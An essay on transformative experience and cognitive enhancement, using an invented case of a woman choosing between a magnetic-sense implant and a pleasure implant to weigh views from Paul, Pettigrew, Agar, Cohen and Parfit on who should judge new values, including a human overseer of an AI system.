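# How humans would evaluate new values gained through cognitive enhancement

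## What counts as a new value, and who might judge it

Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs, implants, training or other means to extend what a mind can do. Most debate about it concerns abilities people already value, such as memory and attention. But an enhancement could also change what a person values. Someone with a new sense, a new drive or much greater intelligence might come to care about things nobody cared about before, which raises the question of who could tell whether those new values were good. She has an interest in the answer, and so does anyone who relies on her judgment, including people who have put her in charge of an AI system.

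An invented case helps separate the parts of this question. A clinic offers Ana, a healthy adult, a brain implant that senses magnetic fields. With this *compass implant*, she would feel which way is north and sense the fields around motors and power lines, much as she now feels warmth on her skin. The clinic also sells a *pleasure implant*, which would do the same and also make her enjoy certain magnetic patterns for their own sake.

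Both devices contain a sensory module, an added channel that gives the brain a new kind of information. Only the pleasure implant contains a motivational module, an added or altered drive that changes what a person wants or enjoys. Ana is the unenhanced self while she is still deciding and the enhanced self once she wakes up after surgery.

Gaining new senses through enhancement is plausible. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Could Enhance Our Senses* describes how scientists used brain implants to teach rats to "see" infrared light, and mentions that people might one day sense magnetic north. Science History Institute's *Making Senses* introduces Nic Fox, who has a device embedded in his chest that vibrates when he faces magnetic north.

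### Three kinds of newness

Suppose Ana has one of the implants, and a year later a friend asks what has changed in her life.

She might answer that she no longer gets lost. In that case the implant has given her a new means to an old goal, since she already wanted to find her way home before the operation. Anyone can use a map and a stopwatch to test whether she now does it better, so the friend can judge the result without feeling magnetism.

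Or she might answer that the magnetic field around the old tram depot is beautiful. Ana already cared about beauty in music and landscapes, as most people do, so only the object of her caring is new. Her friend knows what it is to find something beautiful and want to protect it. But he cannot perceive the field, so he cannot tell whether it is beautiful or Ana has poor taste.

Ana might also give a stranger answer. She might want certain field patterns to persist, give up money and friendships to preserve them, and deny that beauty, pleasure or curiosity has anything to do with it. That would be a new final value, the term philosophers use for a value a person holds for its own sake. Her friend would lack both her perception and any similar concern to compare with hers.

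A new value is something a person cares about for its own sake after an enhancement but did not, and perhaps could not, care about before. The beauty of the depot and the survival of the patterns are new values for Ana, but getting home is not. Only the new values raise the full problem, because Ana's old goals are no longer a test that everyone can apply.

The line between a new object and a new final value is blurry because it depends on how broadly we describe the old concern. If Ana always valued pleasure, perhaps the pleasure implant only gives her another source of it. A rough test is to offer her a pill that produces the same enjoyment without the magnetic pattern. If she would be just as happy with the pill, she values the enjoyment, as she did before. If she insists on the pattern itself, the case for a new final value is stronger, but not conclusive, because people also refuse substitutes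 for a spouse, and that kind of love is familiar.

The modules do not correspond neatly to these outcomes either. Ana could take the compass implant and grow to love the tram depot without any engineered enjoyment, or take the pleasure implant and treat the result like a fondness for sweets. Only evidence can show how an implant affects what she ends up caring about.

### "Enhancement" as an evaluative word

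*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving or augmenting systems, inside or outside the head, that process information. Those capacities include perception, attention, understanding, memory and the use of information to guide behavior. The compass implant fits this definition because it extends perception. The pleasure implant fits less well. *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement* (Carter and Pritchard 2019) separates improvements in such things as memory and reasoning from changes to the emotions and the will, and the pleasure implant, as a motivational module, belongs with the second group.

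Carter and Pritchard also point out that "enhancement" is a normative concept, which makes sense only relative to some dimension of evaluation. In their example, which is close to Ana's case, a man called Chip has a computer chip in his brain without knowing it. Whenever he considers which direction he is facing, he forms a correct belief, but he has no idea why his beliefs keep turning out right. Another man has an equally reliable implant that is better integrated with the rest of his mind, so his beliefs about direction don't clash with his understanding of how he gets them. If the aim of cognition is true belief, the two implants are equally good. If the aim is knowledge, the integrated one is better, because most epistemologists deny that a reliable process gives a person knowledge when he has no conception of it. Carter and Pritchard prefer a third standard, cognitive achievement, partly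 because they think a person can understand why something is so without strictly knowing it. So the ranking of two implants depends on the standard used, even when they provide only a sense of direction and no new values.

Medical ethics has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) compares several definitions of enhancement. On the "functional-augmentative" approach, an intervention enhances a capacity if it enables the capacity to do more of what it normally does. That cannot cover a sense Ana never had. Earp and colleagues give the example of implanted magnets, which some people have used for "magnetic vision", a capacity that would not exist without the intervention. On another approach, enhancement means improving a person beyond what good health requires, which leaves open whether Ana's implant improves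 her. Earp and colleagues' own definition is welfarist: an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that increases the chances of leading a good life in the circumstances. By that definition, weakening a capacity can be an enhancement, as when a drug dulls a soldier's memories of war, and adding a capacity is not always one.

Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, objects that the welfarist definition settles little until its defenders say what well-being is. Whether Ana's pleasure implant counts as an enhancement under that definition, for example, depends on the theory of well-being. Hedonists, who identify well-being with pleasure, would say she gains if she enjoys her life more overall. Those who identify well-being with satisfied desires would have to ask whether to count the desires Ana has now or the ones the implant will give her. Objective-list theorists,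 who hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, would have to decide whether delight in magnetic patterns belongs on the list, though none of them has ever felt it. Hirsch adds that if well-being depends on the attitudes of the individual, nobody can say in general, or in advance, whether an intervention counts as an enhancement.

Bostrom and Roache suggest that individuals will often be best placed to decide for themselves, because the benefit of an enhancement depends so much on personal values. This is sensible advice about a memory pill, but it helps Ana less because the pleasure implant would change the values she would use to decide. It therefore seems safer to use "enhancement" to mean only an added or heightened capacity, and to leave open whether the person is better off.

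### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the standard terms for this predicament in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a pungent fruit. People do not know what it tastes like, or how much they will value the taste, until they try it, even if they have heard many descriptions. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or values.

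Many experiences are of only one kind. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but rarely changes their lives. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences of both kinds. Her opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, uses an extreme example in which the convert gains new senses and a taste for blood. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) describes how one change can lead to the other. Once people know what an experience is like, they can imagine further situations that involve it, and what they discover this way can alter what they care about. Paul concludes that nobody can choose such an experience rationally by picturing what life afterwards would be like.

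The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* names David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit as forerunners. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognize it, rather than knowledge of a fact. If Lewis was right, Ana could tell her friend every fact about magnetic fields and he would still lack that ability, much as someone can read every book on cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle.

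Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, a mid-1980s essay in the theory of choice, describes a class of "big" personal decisions that ordinary decision theory handles badly. Such a decision is irreversible and likely to change both a person's beliefs and her values, so that she becomes a different person. She knows all this when she chooses, and she later judges how her life has gone by comparing it with the option she turned down.

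By these definitions the compass implant is epistemically transformative, but we don't yet know whether it also changes Ana's values. The pleasure implant would probably be transformative in both ways, but not quite as Paul describes. In her account, new parents come to care differently by finding out what parenthood is like. Ana's surgeons would install the liking directly, so it need not depend on anything she learned about magnetic fields. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open empirical question whether epistemic change has to come before personal change or whether the two can happen at the same time. Tubig and Klein's *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* considers whether enhancement by deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, counts as transformative.

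A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) shows why it is hard to decide who should judge new values, even without an implant. A man hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He now approved of having a boring parent's preferences, though he had not wanted them before. Ullmann-Margalit responded to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

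### Overseers and preference sources

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit set aside decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a judge's sentence or a statesman's decision to go to war. Ana might hold a role like that. Suppose an AI system plans the routes of new power lines in her region. She could be its overseer, a person who holds an AI system to a standard by checking, correcting or stopping it on behalf of others. Or she could be a preference source, a person or group whose preferences supply that standard because the AI's developers designed it to learn and serve those preferences.

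Both roles require competence to judge, meaning the knowledge and abilities needed to get the answer right. They can also require standing to judge for others. A person with standing has the right to decide, which gives other people reason to accept her verdict even if they would have decided differently. The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant, usually before the child is three. The parents have standing because the child cannot choose and somebody has to. But their competence is questionable, because parents who have always been deaf, or always been able to hear, do not know what the other condition is like. People also often have competence without standing. A good sommelier may know better than the customer which wine the customer would enjoy, but has no right to order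 it for them.

Suppose Ana oversees the power-line system. With the compass implant, she notices a cable fault that her colleagues missed. She has become more competent, and her standing as overseer is unchanged, provided she still wants what the residents want, which is safe and cheap electricity. With the pleasure implant, she may begin to approve longer and more expensive routes because she finds the magnetic fields around them beautiful. Her senses are still as sharp, but the residents chose someone to apply *their* concerns, and they would have a fair complaint even if magnetic beauty were as valuable as she believes. Proposals to augment humans to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, could deliberately put people in Ana's position.

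If Ana is instead a preference source, then to be competent she only has to convey accurately through her words and choices what she wants, whether or not it is worth wanting. If the AI serves her alone, she needs no standing to judge for anybody else, but somebody has to decide whether it should follow the preferences she had when she commissioned it or the ones she had when she came home from the clinic. If it serves the whole region, somebody has to decide how much her new preferences should weigh against those of neighbors who cannot feel what she feels and who will pay for the longer cables.

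### Five views on who should judge

An OUPblog post about deciding whether to adopt a child raises the question of whose values should count: the person's current values, those of their possible future selves, or a compromise between them. Philosophers have defended versions of all three answers, and there are also two other positions.

One view, which draws on Paul, is that nobody can judge a new value before feeling it. Another is that the decision should rest on present values, meaning those of the unenhanced Ana or, where others have a stake, of the unenhanced people around her. Some hold that the enhanced person is the better judge because she has lived both before and after the change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would base the decision on a weighted total of what the person's earlier and later selves value. Another view is that a new value's authority depends on how the person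 came to have it. This view draws on Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, the slow effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp.

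## The view that a new value cannot be judged before it is felt

Before Ana signs the clinic's consent form, she could try to choose the way decision theorists recommend. She would list the possible outcomes of each option and give each outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. She would then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add the results to get the option's expected value. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that Ana cannot do this because she cannot assign a utility to life with a magnetic sense.

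Applied to the compass implant, the argument has four steps:

1. To choose rationally, Ana needs a value for each outcome of each option.
2. The value of living with the implant depends largely on what living with it is like.
3. Ana cannot know what it is like until she has the implant.
4. So she has no value for that outcome, and the calculation cannot start.

Paul (2014) said in *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to scientists, that the utility of such an outcome is in a certain sense "not defined". This is a stronger claim than saying that Ana is uncertain. Someone who bets on a horse does not know whether it will win, but she knows what the winnings are worth to her. Ana might be sure that the surgery will succeed and still not know what success is worth to her. She also cannot rationally turn down the implant on these grounds, because she does not know what she would be missing.

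In *Becoming a Vampire*, a person is deciding whether to become a vampire. Her friends have all converted, and they tell her that life now has a purpose it never had before, though they can't explain it to a human. Paul sees two problems with relying on them alone. Their reports cannot convey what being a vampire is like, and they now have vampires' preferences, so their enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. A similar real-life case is a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. Thinking harder will not help him, because he lacks the experience of hearing.

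Paul limits the argument to people who want to choose by considering what their lives would be like. Ana might have other reasons, such as a job finding faults in buried cables. But Villiger (2024) explains in the survey *Transformative Experience* that Paul thinks the unknown part of an outcome's value could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known about it. If standing near a refrigerator turned out to be agony, Ana would not care much that she had become good at finding cable faults.

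### Why a new sense is the hardest case

Most critics of step 3 focus on parenthood, Paul's main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about what being a parent is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting and raising a cat. Paul answered Harman that a person with close enough experience may already have gone through the transformation, in which case having a child would not be transformative for her. This answer protects the theory, but it means that fewer choices are transformative than it first seemed, and that each person has to guess whether hers is one of them.

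Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) modeled how people use similar experiences to predict what a new one will be like. A shopper who sees a yellow grape for the first time can place it beside green and red grapes in a mental tree of foods and expect it to taste similar. If she had never eaten a grape, she could go up a level and reason from other fruits. The higher she goes, the vaguer her prediction. To predict what a magnetic sense is like, Ana would have to go nearly to the top of such a tree, where she knows only that it is a kind of perception.

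Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, think that even this gives some basis for a judgment. They discuss Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's invented character who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. If Mary finds most sights beautiful, loves novelty and longs to feel what other people feel, she can reasonably expect to enjoy seeing red. Ana could examine her own temperament in the same way, but a longing to feel what other people feel would give her much less reason to expect to enjoy a magnetic sense, because hardly anybody would share it with her, while billions of people see red.

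Other critics think people could imagine these experiences if they were better at imagining. Amy Kind thinks the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that a person with a strong imagination can start from an afternoon of babysitting and scale up to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly thinks we fail because some details never occur to us. Most people, for instance, have not considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Ana has probably overlooked similar details, such as whether she could sleep with a transformer humming outside her room, and a good clinic would tell her about them.

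But a person can only scale up from an experience of the same kind. She can use an afternoon with a child to imagine eighteen years with one, but she cannot arrive at color by imagining louder or softer sounds. Ana can picture the magnetic field around a motor as warmth that grows as she approaches, and she may get the pattern right, but she will still be imagining warmth. The encyclopedia accordingly describes both replies, from similar experience and from imagination, as weakest when someone gains or loses a sense. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is good evidence against Paul's general pessimism about imagination, but weaker evidence about a sense that nobody has yet had, because no one can check forecasts about that sense against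 what happened.

In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) apply Paul's argument to enhancement, which they compare with learning to swim. A beginner doesn't know what swimming is like, but she can watch swimmers, and the experience seldom changes anyone so much that she no longer identifies with her earlier self. They argue that some cognitive or moral enhancements might instead create a "radically" unbridgeable gap, so that an unenhanced person could not even conceive of what life after enhancement is like, however much information she collected. They conclude that it may be impossible to choose an enhancement rationally when its purpose is to gain a value that only the experience reveals.

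One of Lyreskog and McKeown's own examples suggests how a person could judge a new value before feeling it. A game-show contestant who wants to win as much money as possible must pick one of two closed boxes. One is orange and fluffy and the other is purple and shiny, but these facts don't help her choose. Then the host tells her that purple boxes always hold the larger prize. She now has an excellent reason to pick purple, although she still has not seen inside. Lyreskog and McKeown use the example to show that a rational choice needs enough of the right information. It also shows that the right information can be about how good something is, without describing the thing itself.

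### Treating an unknown value as an unknown fact

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew proposes that we treat uncertainty about our own utilities like uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain. He calls this the redescription strategy. He imagines a bet on a coin in which heads wins him toast with Vegemite, which he has never tasted, and tails costs him £1. If the only possible states of the world are heads and tails, he can't evaluate the bet, because he doesn't know what utility to assign to heads. So he divides the states more finely. One becomes "heads, and I value Vegemite toast at 5", another "heads, and I value it at −5", and so on for every utility he might turn out to have. Each finer state specifies the utility, so he is uncertain only about which state is actual, and decision theory can represent that uncertainty with probabilities.

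Pettigrew can list these possibilities without knowing what Vegemite tastes like, because they are only numbers. He can also collect evidence about which number applies to him, as he would for any other fact.

Suppose that 70% of people who have received the compass implant value life with it at 10, and the other 30% value it at −10. Ana values staying as she is at 2. If she has no reason to think herself unusual, she can give herself a 70% chance of being one of the satisfied recipients:

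Expected value of the implant = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −10) = 7 − 3 = 4

Since 4 is more than 2, Ana should have the operation. If only 60% of recipients were satisfied, the implant's expected value would fall to 2, the same as staying as she is, and below 60% she should not have it. Step 3 of Paul's argument still holds, because Ana does not know what magnetism feels like, but step 4 does not follow from it.

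Dougherty and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simpler case. Mary hears that a fair outside her walls has a free attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands have gone in, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. The same reasoning applies to bad experiences, since people who have never been tortured can tell that they would hate it and would be irrational to accept it for a couple of dollars. Behavior can also be evidence. Anyone who watches a dog chase a tennis ball along a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

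Paul has accepted that Mary can rationally trust the testimony in the Mystery Closet, but she replies that people who go through life's large transformations often disagree about how good they were. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this disagreement makes the choice harder, but deny that the difficulty comes from the novelty of the experience. They distinguish between not knowing what a particular experience is like and not knowing which of several experiences one will have, two kinds of ignorance that Paul's examples tend to combine. When Paul warns that a new vampire might find chicken blood disgusting and crave human blood instead, the frightening part is not knowing which kind of vampire one will be. Decision theory is designed to handle this second kind of ignorance, which a commuter also faces when she wonders whether she will walk home wet or dry.

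This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it also keeps Paul's argument from proving far too much.

If the value of an experience were undefined for anyone who did not know what it was like, Mary could not rationally accept a first date, because dates sometimes lead to having children.

In practice, other people's reports may be poor evidence. Pettigrew notes that he would stop using survey answers to predict his own utilities if the respondents' utilities differed drastically from his in every other part of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. Ana may be in a worse position, because with a new device nobody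 knows which traits matter, and perhaps people with migraines, for example, hate it. People who like the device may also be more willing to answer the clinic's questions.

### Rational fear of the new

It does not seem irrational to refuse a new sense simply because one has no idea what it would be worth. Yet redescription implies that once Ana has written down 4 and 2, declining the implant is a mistake, unless she has already included a dislike of novelty in the numbers.

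Such a refusal can be rational if utilities are allowed to be indeterminate, as they are in the philosopher Isaac Levi's decision theory. Suppose Ana values staying as she is at 2, but has so little evidence about life with the implant that she can say only that any value from −10 to 10 is reasonable. The implant is better than staying as she is on some of these values and worse on others, so neither option is ruled out. She may then turn to a second consideration, such as avoiding the worst possible result. Since the implant could be as bad as −10, she can rationally decline it.

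This does not excuse every refusal, since every number Mary could reasonably adopt in the Mystery Closet favors going in. Indeterminate utility is therefore consistent with part of Paul's view, that some outcomes have no definite value for a person beforehand. But whether an outcome has a definite value for her depends on how much evidence she has. She might have no defensible number for a compass implant if she were the first person to receive one, but a fairly good number if she were the ten-thousandth.

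### Whether borrowed numbers make the choice inauthentic

Paul has another objection to redescription that would apply even with excellent evidence. She thinks people want to make large decisions authentically, "in a way that is true to ourselves", by assessing their preferences from their own point of view. On this view, a woman who consults a table of other people's satisfaction scores has handed the decision to strangers. Paul compares this to obeying a moral code whose values one does not share.

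Pettigrew denies that the cases are alike. Someone who obeys an alien moral code sets her own utilities aside, whereas Ana is trying to find out what hers will be. She looks at other recipients only because they may resemble her, and she would ignore them if she learned that they did not. If she were merely deferring to the majority, the resemblance would not matter. Dougherty and colleagues add that a decision can be "first-personal" either because it relies on imagining the experience from the inside or because it aims at satisfying one's own desires. They think authenticity plausibly requires the second, and that testimony is compatible with it.

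These replies work well for the compass implant if Ana's tastes stay roughly as they are, but less well for the case Paul described in her 2014 talk. A woman thinks of herself as essentially child-free and has no wish for children. All the research indicates, and all her friends say, that she would rate her life far higher if she became a parent. To maximize utility, it seems, she should replace her present self with a happier one. She can predict her future utility, but she objects to acquiring the preferences that would produce it. Ana could have the same objection to the pleasure implant, and a larger survey would not answer it.

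### Choosing in order to find out

Paul suggests that people considering a transformative experience ask a different question, and she does not conclude that they should refuse the experience. Ana could ask whether she wants to discover what life with the implant would be like and who she would become, instead of whether that life would be good. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. Ana can answer that question now, from her own point of view, so the choice could be rational and authentic.

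Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts curiosity as a good reason to taste durian, since nothing else of importance is at stake. But it would sound frivolous and self-absorbed to say that one joined a war, or had a child, to find out how it felt, because those decisions involve other people's lives. If Ana lived alone and could have the compass implant removed after a month, curiosity might be reason enough to get it. It would be a poor reason for someone whose neighbors rely on her to keep their electricity cheap.

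Bykvist also asks how Ana can know what the revelation is worth. If its value lies in how the discovery feels, she cannot know that in advance either. He reports that learning the taste of Vegemite felt quite different from learning what it is to be a parent. If its value lies simply in her wanting to know, she can weigh her curiosity against her other concerns like any ordinary desire, and she had no need to change the question. Revelation is also little help when both options are transformative. Ana would discover something different with the compass implant than with the pleasure implant, and she cannot choose between them just by wanting to discover something.

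Another distinction in Bykvist's paper helps to show how much Ana can learn from testimony. He loves fermented cabbage, but he wants to eat it in future only if he still likes it then. He wants to be honest in later life, however, even if he stops caring about honesty. If a fondness for magnetic fields is like a fondness for cabbage, Ana can judge the implant reasonably well from how pleased other recipients are. If the implant would lead her to neglect her friends, she can conclude much less from the recipients' satisfaction, because she cares now about being a good friend and does not want to become someone who is happy without being one.

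## The view that present values should decide

Some philosophers hold that Ana should decide based on the values she has before the operation, such as her wish to be a good friend, even if she knows she would later be glad to have chosen otherwise.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, finds it plausible that people have no alternative to judging by their present values. He doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we want, and Ana does not yet have the values the implant would give her. But it does not follow that she should refuse the implant. Her present values might include curiosity about other ways of living, or trust in whatever a more perceptive Ana would come to care about. She needs a further argument to conclude that she should protect the particular things she cares about now. The philosophers Nicholas Agar and G. A. Cohen each offer one.

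### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises people's abilities to levels within or close to what is possible for humans today. He rejects radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond those levels. He writes mostly about greatly increased intelligence and lifespan, but a new sense might also count as radical enhancement.

Agar's main worry is what he calls transformative change. In the definition Blackford quotes, this is a change to someone's mental or physical characteristics that "warrants" a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Unlike Paul's definition, it does not require her to learn what a new experience is like. Agar's example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with emotionless "pod people" who care above all about converting everyone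 else. According to Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Agar concludes that being a pod person is not objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lives. But Agar also concludes that a human would be making a mistake if she became one, even if she knew she would later have reason to be glad of it.

The general argument goes like this:

1. Radical enhancement would make a person stop caring about many things she cares about now.
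2. She values some of these things, such as her marriage, for themselves, and not just because they satisfy her.
3. Losing them would be a loss by her present standards, even if her enhanced self did not mind.
4. No neutral standard requires her to judge by her enhanced self's values instead.
5. So she has a reason to refuse, even if the enhanced life would contain better things.

In support of step 1, Agar argues that if Ana became vastly more intelligent and her partner did not, she might find their shared interests too simple, and their relationship could come to resemble one between an adult and a child. If both had the treatment, their interests might diverge. Agar also thinks people would lose some of the "internal goods" of their activities, those that belong to the activity itself. A chess player with a radically enhanced brain might win more prize money but miss much of what now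 makes chess worth playing.

Step 3 is why coming to approve of a change later would not show that the choice was right. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, reports Agar's point that many transformative changes are "rationally irreversible", meaning that someone who has gone through one may no longer be able to see that it was an error. For example, a pod person would approve of the conversion whether or not it was a mistake.

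Agar bases step 4 on species relativism, the claim that members of one species can properly value experiences that lack value for members of another. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he writes that being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior, but that his own values make it wrong for him to become either. Davies thinks the argument works better without the reference to species. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has reason to resist the change even though ruthless capitalism is entirely human. By the same reasoning, Ana has to show only that she cares a great deal about what a love of magnetic fields would displace, not that such a love is inhuman.

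This gives her little reason to refuse the compass implant, unless the new sense changes what she cares about. The pleasure implant is more worrying, because evenings at the tram depot might replace evenings with her friend, and her delight in the depot would not make up for the loss by her present standards.

### Cohen's defense of existing things

Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, and an unlikely defender of conservatism. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias "in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with a story about Michelangelo. Suppose he had carved his David from a unique material and later realized that he could destroy it and use the material for a statue of Eve. Everyone agrees that Eve would be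 more beautiful. Cohen's argument then has five steps:

1. If only the amount of beauty mattered, Michelangelo should destroy David.
2. But it seems wrong to destroy it.
3. So David matters as the particular statue it is, and not only for the beauty it contains.
4. Eve does not exist yet, so it cannot matter in that way.
5. There is therefore a reason to keep David, though a large enough gain could outweigh it.

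Cohen calls this particular value. He distinguishes it from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress although she could afford a finer one. Cohen allows that other considerations can override both kinds of value, and thinks that justice always does. He believes that even then we should regret what we have lost.

Agar's argument depends on the absence of a neutral standard, but Cohen's does not. Cohen can admit that Ana's new values would be objectively better and still say that she has a reason to keep the old ones.

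It is less clear what the implant would destroy. Cohen would have no objection to a museum that acquired Eve and kept David, and the compass implant seems to be a similar addition. But Cohen also thought that human nature was worth preserving, faults included. He would not want genetic manipulation to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they help make human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Ana could similarly decline an improvement to her character because the character she has is hers.

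Pugh and colleagues reply that a conservative can welcome some changes of this kind. They describe a husband, Charles, whose envy is ruining his marriage. If he takes a drug that reduces his envy, he gives up a trait to keep something he values far more. They also discuss Cohen's example of All Souls, an Oxford college whose identity he wanted to preserve without keeping every detail the same. The college kept its identity when it installed plumbing and electricity, but it could not do so as easily if it put a glass tower in the middle of the main quad.

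Pugh and colleagues suspect that history explains much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. If Michelangelo had just finished Eve and wanted to destroy it to make something better, there would be a much stronger case for letting him. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that even someone who wants to maximize value can explain many of the cases by treating historical significance as part of what makes an object valuable.

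Unlike her friendship, Ana's love of the depot has no history, but it would acquire one if she had the operation. Twenty years later, she could use Cohen's argument to justify keeping the implant. The argument therefore supports keeping her present values now and her new values later, so it cannot show that the unenhanced self is the better judge.

### The young Russian

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* describes a man who tries to bind his later self. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking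 for her consent is only his corrupted later self.

In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She may well feel that she cannot, because she made the promise to the young man, and the person in front of her has no right to release her from it.

The Russian need not mean that he will literally die. Davies points out that Cohen and Agar both use "identity" more loosely, to refer to what makes a person's continued existence matter to her. The Russian could keep all his memories and still lose what he thought was worth preserving.

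Many people seem to think about identity in a similar way. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which mental changes would make someone a different person. Participants considered cases such as a brain transplant and a pill that alters one part of the mind. They judged that changes to moral traits affect identity most, more than lost memories or altered desires, and changes to perception much less. By this ranking, the compass implant would leave Ana much as she was. Even a new fondness for magnetic patterns would be a fairly minor change, unless it led her to betray her friends or the residents who rely on her.

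These experiments show what people believe about identity, but they cannot show that a changed person has lost the right to decide. Research that Molouki and colleagues discussed in 2020 also suggests that people think a change for the worse disrupts the self more than an improvement does. If so, people judge whether Ana is still herself partly by judging whether her new values are good. It would then be circular to argue that the new values are bad because she is no longer herself.

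The Russian's case becomes less persuasive if we reverse his politics. Suppose a young landowner despises the peasants and fears that he will grow kinder with age. He signs a document that prevents him from ever giving them the land, and makes his wife promise to enforce it. If he later repents, few people would think she should hold him to it. This suggests that we side with the young socialist largely because we like his ideals, and not because the earlier self has priority. Blackford argues similarly that if our ancestors had foreseen the decline of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented it, and that most of us are glad they did not. A defender of present values can reply that we are glad because we judge by the values we ended up with. But then present values have authority only for the people who hold them at the time, and our ancestors would have been right to prevent the change.

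Binding one's later self, as the Russian does, makes more sense when the decision affects other people. Before her operation, Ana could ask the power company to ignore any request she later makes to move a cable for the sake of its beauty. The residents' interest in cheap electricity would justify this arrangement, even if Ana is the same person after the enhancement.

### How far values would really shift

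Davies doubts that enhancement would cut people off from their present lives as thoroughly as Agar expects. A music lover with a greatly enhanced mind might tire of Bach and prefer something too complex for anyone to follow now, but she would probably still love music. If she and her partner had built their relationship on music, they could go on sharing it. Even if only one of them were enhanced, they could still enjoy food, travel, sex and conversation together. Highly intelligent people often like simple pastimes, provided they also have other things to do.

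Davies also notes that relationships can survive one partner's dementia, though he admits the comparison is limited. A person with dementia needs care and is less aware of the gap between the partners, and couples would avoid the disease if they could.

He concludes that Agar has identified a risk, which people should weigh against the benefits of enhancement. The risk will matter less to people who dislike who they are, or whose relationships are not central to how they see themselves. Agar objects only to very powerful enhancements, so the benefits may be large enough to outweigh the risk in the cases that worry him.

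These doubts apply less strongly to the pleasure implant. Agar has to guess how greater intelligence would affect people's attachments, whereas Ana's surgeons intend to change what she enjoys. It remains uncertain whether the new enjoyment would displace her old ones.

### Testing for status quo bias

Ana's reluctance might also come from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect it:

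1. Someone objects that increasing a quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also be bad.
3. If she says yes, ask why the present level happens to be better than anything above or below it.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

There can be good reasons to keep a quantity as it is. Evolution may have adjusted it to suit our circumstances, or changing it may be costly or dangerous. But suppose Ana objects that one more sense would give her too many things to care about. She would presumably also refuse to lose her sense of smell in order to have fewer things to care about, so she has to explain why her present number of senses is the right one.

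Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who think they can answer the first. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can prevent this with a therapy that raises it by the same amount. Later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than before unless the doctors reverse the therapy. Anyone who would leave the therapy in place will find it hard to argue that higher intelligence is bad.

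The test works less well for new values. Intelligence can go up or down, but a love of magnetic patterns has no obvious opposite. Removing Ana's love of music would not be the opposite of what the pleasure implant does.

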